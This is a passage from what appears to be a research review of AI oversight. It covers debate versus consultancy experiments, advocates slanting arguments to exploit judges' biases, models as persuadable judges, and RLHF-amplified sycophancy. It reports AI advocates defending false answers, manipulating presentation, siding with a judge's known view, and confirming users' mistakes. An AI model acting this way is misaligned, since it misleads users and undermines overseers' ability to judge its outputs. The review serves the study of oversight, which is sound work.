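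The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles several thousand words long. The advocates read the whole text. The judge gets the question and two possible answers, and must decide from the advocates' arguments which one the text supports. This lets any adult stand in for an overseer who knows less than the advocates, while the experimenters still know which answer is correct.

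Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with human judges in 2022, using arguments written by people. Writers who knew the text made a short case for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and judges who hadn't read the whole text chose between the two answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, but excerpts people had picked from the text did. A follow-up added a round of counterarguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

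Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used longer exchanges in which the judge could ask questions and the advocates could support their points with verified quotations. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Two of the researchers judged 36 debates between people and got every one right. They thought more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but not those in consultancies. Judges were also more accurate in debates, and less accurate in consultancies, when the advocates were skilled humans rather than AIs, as supporters of debate predict.

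Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human advocates with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor any arguments. The researchers also made the advocates more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one a model judge rated highest. In debates, this raised judges' accuracy because the advocates improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so were right less often, according to *Confirmation bias*.

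A gain of 28 points is large, but the judges started without the text, so an honest advocate could often settle the question with a quotation, which a dishonest one couldn't invent. Parrish's excerpts suggest that evidence from the text matters more than the arguing. Carro and colleagues likewise think that debate probably helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold.

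### What debate should have to beat

In these experiments, consultants have to defend a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will therefore be right half the time, however much the consultant knows. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2024 that this makes consultancy a weak baseline. Roger proposed open consultancy instead, where the model chooses which answer to defend and its training reward is an evaluator's rating of how likely that answer is to be right.

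The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an advocate that has read the text would pick the right answer to 95% of the questions. In an open consultancy, a judge who always believed the advocate would also be right 95% of the time, well above the 84% that Michael's judges achieved with debate.

I think both baselines are worth having. Open consultancy tests whether debate is more useful than trusting a knowledgeable system that mostly tries to give the right answer. Assigned consultancy shows what happens when a system argues for something false, which is the case overseers worry about most. It may understate that danger, since developers train models to be truthful and a model may argue weakly for an answer it would not have chosen. Roger's training step matters for a similar reason, because without it the consultant has not been trained to persuade.

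*Confirmation bias* tested a simple version of open consultancy, without the training. In its first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants the model was usually right but not always. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model, and gave probabilities again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

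Reading both cases made people more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but the study found no overall advantage. These results are consistent if people became less accurate on the other questions. For example, if GPT-4 were wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 12-point gain on those would add three points overall, and a four-point loss on the rest would cancel it. As models make fewer mistakes, reading both cases will help on fewer questions and could make people doubt more right answers. It could still be worthwhile if the rare mistakes are serious.

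In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People who can choose what to look up don't necessarily check the weak points, so telling overseers to do their own research is much weaker protection than giving them a specific check.

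The same paper re-examines an encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, though this may be because people chat longer about harder questions. Participants may have done well overall just by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. A team that succeeds this way will lose its advantage once the model knows what the person knows.

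### Judges who already have an opinion

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with strong views about COVID-19, choosing 34 people with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges rated specific claims as true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued about each claim over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given them, and judges could ask questions. Each judge took part in several sessions, and the study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies in total.

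Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The paper emphasises that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and only 4.7 among sceptics, where it could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the larger lead does not show that it worked better for mainstream judges. Consultancy, however, lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by five.

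Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the lone consultant more than sceptics did. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 61% abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities also trust a chatbot that cites scientific papers. However, each person judged more than once, and an analysis that accounted for this did not confirm that judges' beliefs changed the effect of the format.

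Even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Within three rounds, they convinced 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer still convinced 51% of the judges who had started out right.

Consultancy also made judges overconfident. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

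The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10% across COVID-19 and climate change. The lead on COVID-19 was already at the top of that range, so the lead on climate change was presumably smaller.

The experiment is a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it looks, because general scepticism about COVID-19 barely affected judges' initial answers to these particular claims. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right 61% of the time and mainstream judges 64%. To test whether debate can correct a belief, researchers need questions that the belief leads people to answer wrongly.

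### Verdicts before and after the argument

Carro and colleagues built such questions in 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as synthetic embryo models and computers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. For each development, they wrote a true general belief, a false one, and ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and accept the statement that the country only funded research into such flights.

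About half the judges in each condition held the true general belief and half the false one. Each judge saw a single debate or consultancy, so none could learn the advocates' habits from earlier sessions. Neither side had a hidden text or was told which answer was right. The two advocates wrote each round at the same time, and the researchers produced every debate in both orders so neither side always came first.

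Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Yet the consultancy judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, more than the debate judges' rise from 58 to 68. The debate judges could only read, but being able to ask questions didn't protect the consultancy judges from becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

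The consultancy group started ten points ahead, so comparing the changes in accuracy is a little unfair to consultancy. The final gap of about nine points could also be due to chance. The misleading and correction rates are more informative, and both studies' published results are detailed enough to calculate them.

| Questions and judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Misleading rate | Correction rate |
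|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 64% | 71% | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 63% | 56% | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Debate | 62% | 69% | 17% | 46% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Consultancy | 59% | 64% | 25% | 49% |
| Unfamiliar science | Debate | 41% | 58% | 11% | 35% |
| Unfamiliar science | Consultancy | 51% | 49% | 44% | 41% |

Debate did better than consultancy because far fewer judges abandoned right answers, not because more judges corrected wrong ones. Correction rates were similar throughout, and usually slightly higher for consultancy. In the science experiment, 4 of the 38 judges who started out right ended up wrong after debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. If half the judges in each group had started out right and switched answers at the rates seen in that experiment, final accuracy would have been 62% with debate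 and 49% with consultancy.

The rates also rule out random guessing as an explanation for the debate result. If a group starts below 50% on two-choice questions and its members simply guess again, its accuracy will tend to rise towards 50%, but they will abandon right answers as often as wrong ones. These judges abandoned wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones.

The 16-point gain is probably a high estimate. Another 232 people in the same project read debates and gave a verdict before joining a panel. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one experiment and four in the other, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all 324 people, debate corrected 35% of the judges who were initially wrong and misled 16% of those who were initially right, and accuracy rose by ten points, from 48% to 59%.

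Most of the improvement came from people who held the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among people with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. A further 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58% of the time, about the same as people who answered the question they had seen debated. That wasn't clearly better than guessing, but if the result held up, it would be encouraging, because it would mean that judges had learned something about the topic.

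These questions were also fairly easy for an overseer in one respect, because most depended on a single fact, such as whether the Concorde ever carried passengers. Nobody had to follow a long proof or spot a subtle error in code. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

The formula for accuracy after an argument implies that debate at these rates helps only judges who start out right less than about 70–75% of the time. The rates would probably be different for experts, who should be harder to mislead, but neither experiment included any.

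### When one side slants its case

The advocates in these experiments argued fairly plainly. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the advocates' tactics, and both labelled most of them as presenting conflicting evidence and very few as emotional appeals. An advocate trained to win might argue differently.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested what happens when one side uses a presentation designed to exploit the judge's biases. Language models debated four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges, who hadn't read the stories, read six turns in which each side set the scene, made its case and answered its opponent. They then decided who was guilty. Each of the 369 judges saw one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

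In most debates, the researchers had one advocate slant its case in one of four ways. The slants changed how an advocate reasoned, worded or organised its argument, but the researchers told advocates not to invent facts. They slanted the true side as often as the false one to separate the effect of presentation from that of being right.

Slanting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often the side that spoke first won when it used slanting (67%) and when its opponent did (50%). All four kinds of slant seemed to help, by between 7 and 11 points, but there weren't enough judges to confirm the effect of any one kind.

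In the debates without a slant, the first speaker won 71% of the verdicts, slightly more than when it slanted its case. So the slants seem to have helped only the second speaker, who gained 21 points. But this comparison rests on 72 verdicts about four debates, and one badly argued debate could distort it.

The researchers also showed each slanted debate to six model judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure what an advocate can gain by testing arguments on models before using them on people, not the effect of a typical slanted argument. I find this more worrying than a measurement of unselected arguments would be, because arguments that worked on models also worked on people.

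### Hard to notice, and no better than guessing

Judges were poor at recognising slant. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a slanted debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an unslanted one. Only 30% picked out the slanted side, and 11% identified the kind of slant. Judges familiar with a technique were no less likely to side with the advocate using it.

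The 88 people who identified the slanted side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the slant may have made them less likely to vote for that side, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so voting against an advocate may instead have made people readier to call it biased. Those who identified the slanted side were also no better at finding the culprit, since the slanted side was right half the time.

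Accuracy was 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story. Judges did best on the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and those mysteries may have been easier than the other two. In the unslanted debates, the first speaker won 75% of verdicts when it was right and 68% when it was wrong, which suggests that order mattered, but four stories are too few to be sure. Producing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

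Across all the debates, judges who hadn't read the story named the culprit about 52% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. They did no better when neither side used a slant. This is the most discouraging result, but the paper gives it little attention. In the hidden-text experiments, judges who also hadn't read the text were right 84% and 88% of the time.

This is partly because the researchers chose hard cases. The innocent suspect was the one readers of the original mystery had most often accused. The clues also need interpretation. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bed during a party. One guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Another wears pointed heels that dent carpet. Quotations could confirm both facts, but the judge would still have to decide which matters more.

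In that story, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 29 times out of 34. The others were right 4 times out of 16, often because they were persuaded by the colonel's pockets. This fits the view that overseers do better when they look for evidence that distinguishes between the answers instead of asking who has the better story. But in another mystery, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help only when that evidence points to the right answer.

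### Debate can help and still reward presentation

These results are compatible with the gains that Carro and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate between advocates who both argued plainly. The detective study measured how much an advocate gains by changing its presentation, and its judges gave no verdict beforehand. Judges can be more accurate after hearing both sides and still give extra votes to whichever side slants its case more skilfully.

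A rough calculation shows how both can be true at once. Suppose the honest advocate wins 58% of debates when both sides argue plainly, as in the science experiment. Suppose also that a slant is worth 8.6 points to whoever uses it, and that two slants cancel out. The honest advocate's chances are then:

| | Opponent argues plainly | Opponent slants its case |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advocate argues plainly | 58% | 49% |
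| Honest advocate slants its case | 66% | 58% |

Each advocate does better by slanting, whatever the other does. Training on these verdicts would therefore teach both to slant, even though honesty also helps them win. If they learned at the same pace, the judge would end up no less accurate than before but would have worse debates to read. If the dishonest advocate learned first, the judge would do slightly worse than chance until the honest advocate caught up.

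The numbers come from different questions and different judges, so only the pattern matters. Still, in these two experiments, slanting a case helped an advocate more than half as much as arguing for the true answer instead of the false one, which raised its chance of winning from 42% to 58%. An advocate can slant its case on any question, even when it doesn't know the right answer.

The assumption that two slants cancel out is the weak point. Slanting may help a false case more than a true one, which has better evidence to offer. Two slanted cases might also tire or confuse a judge who could have coped with one. But an honest advocate could spend its turn pointing out the opponent's tricks, which the advocates in the detective study had no instructions to do. Neither study tested a debate in which both sides slant their case, although training on human verdicts would push advocates to do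 so.

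## Model judges facing stronger models

Models used as judges in place of people may know more than most people, but they may also be too weak to follow the advocates. After a debate in experiments, leading models are right more often than people and abandon right answers no more often, while some small models do no better than chance.

### Nine tasks in 2024

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran the first broad test, using debates and consultancies on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could, as in the early experiments with people. In five, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and one task involved images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges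 were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. But consultancy with assigned answers is easy to beat, so the researchers also had each judge answer the questions alone. When the judge couldn't read the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate lowered accuracy for Gemma 7B and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did about as well with or without debate. Debate may work only when the judge needs help and is capable enough to use it.

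Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where a consultant model argues for the answer it prefers. Consultants convinced judges about equally often whether their choice was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would reinforce a model's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. When the model had to debate an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also some of its right ones.

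The researchers suspected that judges did poorly partly because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments. Telling the judges to reason step by step before ruling made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because the weak judges ignored the debaters' good reasoning in favour of their own.

### Five pairings on code and puzzles

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported tests with much newer models. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule behind a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge could see the whole problem.

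A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a copy of the same model acted as critic, first deciding whether it agreed with the answer and then arguing for its own view. A weaker model read everything and ruled the answer right or wrong. In the consultancies, which were also open, the proposer argued alone.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy. For right answers, let P be the share of the judge's approvals that are correct and R the share of right answers that it approves. Then

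F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The same calculation for wrong answers uses the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If three-quarters of the answers are right, a judge that approves every answer is accurate 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debaters solve alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
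| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with simpler judge instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancies. The gains for the three successful pairings therefore range from roughly 7 to 16 points.

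In those three pairings, judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is the more useful improvement for training, since approving a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. On code, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate, so the critic's benefit didn't come only from giving the judge more to read.

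### What the judge has to gain from a critic

The paper explains the split by two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Being better at solving the problems isn't enough. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them, but in the two pairings where debate failed, the critic could check answers only about as well as the judge could alone, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening.

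A judge can benefit from a debate without being able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained 14 points from the debates. It only had to see that a proposed rule failed on a grid the critic had pointed to, which is much easier than discovering the right rule.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claim instead of repeating it. If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input or just report that the critic found a fault. A review of transcripts counted how often judges who reached the correct verdict had done some checking of their own. In the successful pairings, the figure was 78% to 100%. Two judges seem to have checked less often because a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and Qwen3-4B checked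 in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show that each is necessary. A judge that checked every claim would still gain nothing from a critic no better than itself. The experiment also had only five pairings, and the review covered only samples of the code transcripts.

A larger gap in the evidence on persuasion is that these critics argued honestly for their own verdicts. The successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so a judge that simply copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Checking would be much more valuable against a critic that lied. The results show that a weak judge can use honest help, but not that it can resist dishonest help.

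### Why rebuttals added nothing

The researchers also ran a shorter version in which the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict as in the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Judges already knew from the opening statement what to check, and further speeches rarely changed the result. In the other pairings, debate did not help at any length. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three.

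This seems to conflict with the theory of debate, in which later rounds narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it, but a short program or a small grid is already narrow enough to check. Rebuttals might still matter for an argument thousands of steps long, which neither experiment tested. For everyday grading of code, a developer could probably skip the full debate and ask for a single critique.

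### Judges who already have an answer

Factual claims are harder to check because a model judge without a search tool can rely only on its memory and the debate. Carro and colleagues asked eight models the same questions about unfamiliar science and technology that they asked their human judges, and recorded an answer before and after each debate. The misleading and correction rates in the table are calculated from their published counts. The last row shows results for the people who judged single debates in the same project.

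| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Misleading rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 10% | 18% |
| People | 41% | 58% | 11% | 35% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The three small models all got worse. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each fell by about ten points, which could be due to chance.

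The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which don't. Much of that contrast comes from how accurate the judges were before the debate. A judge that started out right 85% of the time, and was misled and corrected at the rates in the last row, would fall to about 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, which isn't much worse. The models' training data probably included most of the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information but could still mislead them on the many questions they had right. The correction rates are also rough, since each of the five models began with only 14 to 30 wrong answers.

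Gemma's collapse has a different cause, a bias toward whichever advocate comes first in the transcript. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the advocate for the true statement came first, close to its accuracy without a debate, but only 27.3% of the time when that advocate came second. It therefore chose the first advocate's statement in about 70% of debates, whichever statement was true, and Llama did the same. An advocate facing such a judge would gain more from speaking first than from arguing better. Showing every debate in both orders makes the contest fair, but it doesn't restore the judge's lost accuracy. Gemma's confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

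### Giving a model a person's beliefs

Few models started with the false general beliefs that many of the human judges held, so Carro and colleagues tried three ways of inducing those beliefs. The simplest was to state the belief in the model's instructions. Another was to add a persona with a religion, a gender and other demographic traits.

The third method directly changed the activity inside the small models. The researchers had a model answer science questions as a character, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. They averaged the difference between its internal activity in that role and as an ordinary assistant, which gave them a direction corresponding to the character. While the model judged, they increased its activity along that direction whenever it fell below a set level.

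These personas are a doubtful proxy for people. Those chosen to hold false beliefs included a peace activist, a pessimistic artist and several religious people, so the method relies on stereotypes about who understands science. The personas also worked poorly on their own, since Llama and Qwen chose the false statement only 34% and 37% of the time when playing them, not much more often than with no persona.

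Stating the belief in the instructions worked better, but it made the judges too consistent. Their answers to specific questions matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. For example, someone may vaguely believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed and still remember the Concorde, but a model playing that person tends to apply the false belief to everything, particularly when its instructions also tell it to respond authentically from that perspective.

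The personas also reacted differently to debate. People with the false belief improved from 20% to 44%. Under the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% and GPT-4o from 18% to 27%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%. A developer who tested a debate procedure on simulated people could therefore conclude that it corrects false beliefs or strengthens them, depending on which model simulated the people. Carro and colleagues note that Rahman and colleagues, using similar methods, found persona judges more accurate than both real people and models without personas.

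### Giving way to a single advocate

An overseer that already has the right answer may abandon it when someone argues back, as the small Llama model tested by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues usually did. Newer models resist persuasion better. Larger models and those trained to reason are also harder to persuade, according to 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues cited in Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026).

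In consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, judging without any assigned belief, gave up 22 of its 162 right answers and corrected 7 of its 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 77%, a statistically significant drop. It gave up 14% of its right answers, far below the 44% for people who questioned a consultant about the same topics, though the people knew less about them to begin with.

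Suttle and Lillis tested how models respond to pushback on questions that divide experts. They used 15 appeal cases in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A model first decided a case from the facts alone. It then saw the case with an argument for the other side, written by GPT-5.1, either in a new conversation or in one that included its first verdict. Each range below covers two versions or settings of a model, usually one with more reasoning and one with less.

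| Judge | Changed verdict when it saw the case afresh | Changed verdict when it saw its own first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70–82% | 53–77% |

Real judges also disagreed about such cases, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake. But the argument was the same in both conditions, so a model that responded only to the argument's quality would have changed its verdict equally often in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict several times as often when the conversation showed that it was contradicting itself at a user's request, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict less often in that condition. Developers could therefore make Claude a steadier judge by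 presenting each argument in a new conversation, but this would make GPT-5.1 change its verdict more often.

### Models as judges in court cases

The main experiment by Suttle and Lillis gave judges an argument from each side. Four models of different ability wrote 1,200 arguments about the 15 cases, and 20 model judges or settings decided about 24,000 trials in total. Each advocate appeared at random on either side of a case, so the merits should cancel out over many trials. If two advocates won m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability with that pair is

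|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score is zero when both advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 0.25.

Every judge favoured the more successful advocates, which won between 58% and about 70% of trials averaged over all pairs, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, they won between 63% and just over 90%. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were generally less persuadable than DeepSeek's, whose non-reasoning version sided with the more successful advocate about 90% of the time in its most unequal pair.

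Some of this is legitimate persuasion, because a better advocate may raise a better legal point. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having models argue against copies of themselves, where only one copy had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though by small margins, so legal content made some difference. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the rest came from style, since a strong model can also make better use of the same legal point.

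A low persuadability score can also be misleading. GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, had the lowest average score of all. But when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random verdicts. Most one-sided arguments also persuaded it, so its low score reflects an inability to tell good arguments from bad ones rather than resistance to persuasion. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping the order changed only 11% of verdicts. A developer choosing a model judge should therefore test both persuadability and sensitivity to order, because a judge that ignores arguments and one that can't follow them may get the same persuadability score.

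In *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland's *Gazette*, Suttle (2026) points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than these models, because finding out would require experiments on judges. The American Arbitration Association has launched a service in which an AI system leads the decision and a person reviews it. If the system tends to side with the better advocate, the reviewer will see a well-reasoned decision whether or not that side should have won.

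### Advocates who believe what they argue

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is hard, but an advocate that defends a wrong answer it sincerely believes isn't lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated lying from being wrong by using questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their view of each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

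Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This fits the idea that insincerity is a handicap, but sincere advocates may also have won partly because the judge already agreed with them. Models from different companies often share moral views. For example, all four consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise.

If sincerity does make advocates more persuasive, it protects an overseer only when their beliefs are true, because a sincerely mistaken model would have the same advantage. The finding is more reassuring about deliberate deception, where a model knows the right answer and argues against it.

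A judge can't detect insincerity from the quality of the writing. In a separate comparison of arguments by the same model, GPT-5-chat rated the ones that went against that model's beliefs higher, especially for clarity and relevance. Letting advocates pick their own answer also doesn't guarantee that they will argue for what they think is true. When the models knew that the judge was likely to disagree with them, they tended to take the judge's side instead.

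### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight would fare as the overseen system pulls further ahead. They used the Elo system, which turns the results of chess games into ratings. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

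An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in that game would win one time in 11, or about 9%.

In Engels and colleagues' debate game, the judge wins by picking the right answer after three rounds of argument. They compared ratings in this game with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. On three of four sets of questions, models with higher general ratings were better judges. Debaters with higher general ratings were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. A gap in general rating doesn't produce an equal gap in the game, so the 9% figure doesn't apply directly.

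They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. For a final system 400 general points above the first overseer, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success with debate, compared with 50% for a judge who picked answers at random.

The 400-point estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue unchanged beyond the data, in which the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart. The finding about stronger debaters is more encouraging, and it comes from debates that the models actually held. But these debaters were only following instructions to argue, and none had practised on the judge.

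## Sycophancy and systems trained on human approval

Unlike those debaters, a chatbot trained with RLHF has in effect practised on its judges, the human raters, through a reward model that stands in for them. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user or sound confident, the reward model learns that preference and training strengthens it, without anyone telling the chatbot to win raters over. The result is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

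### How a slight preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In a simple example based on the paper's equations, a reward model gives an answer C points for being correct and G points for agreeing with the user. If the user is right, a correct answer earns both. If the user is wrong, a correction earns only C and an answer that agrees earns only G.

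On an easy question, most raters can see which answer is correct, so C might be 1.5 and G 0.5. The correction then leads by one point, so under the Bradley–Terry formula raters pick it 73% of the time. On a hard question, few raters can tell, so C might be only 0.3 while G stays at 0.5. The agreeing answer then leads by 0.2 points, and raters pick it 55% of the time.

Training pushes the model towards higher rewards but holds it back from changing too much. If β is the strength of the push, then

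odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β(G − C)).

Suppose the model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training.

| Strength of training (β) | Agrees with the mistake, easy question | Agrees with the mistake, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 93% |

On harder questions, raters favored confirming a user's mistake by 55 to 45, and training on their ratings produced a model that almost always confirms it. The same training nearly eliminated the problem on easy questions, which are the ones a developer can most easily check.

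Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Suppose users are right about 90% of hard questions, and the model is initially correct 80% of the time regardless of what they believe. At β = 20, its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91% because it is almost always correct when the user is right, but its accuracy when the user is wrong falls from 80% to 7%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions, added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the rest, where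 the reward favoured correction.

Shapira and colleagues show that when training optimizes strongly for high scores, a few extremely high-scoring answers that agree with a mistaken user can increase sycophancy, even if corrections score better on average. Training hardly changes a model that already gives the right answer almost every time, because the model produces almost no agreeing answers to reward.

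### What raters and reward models chose

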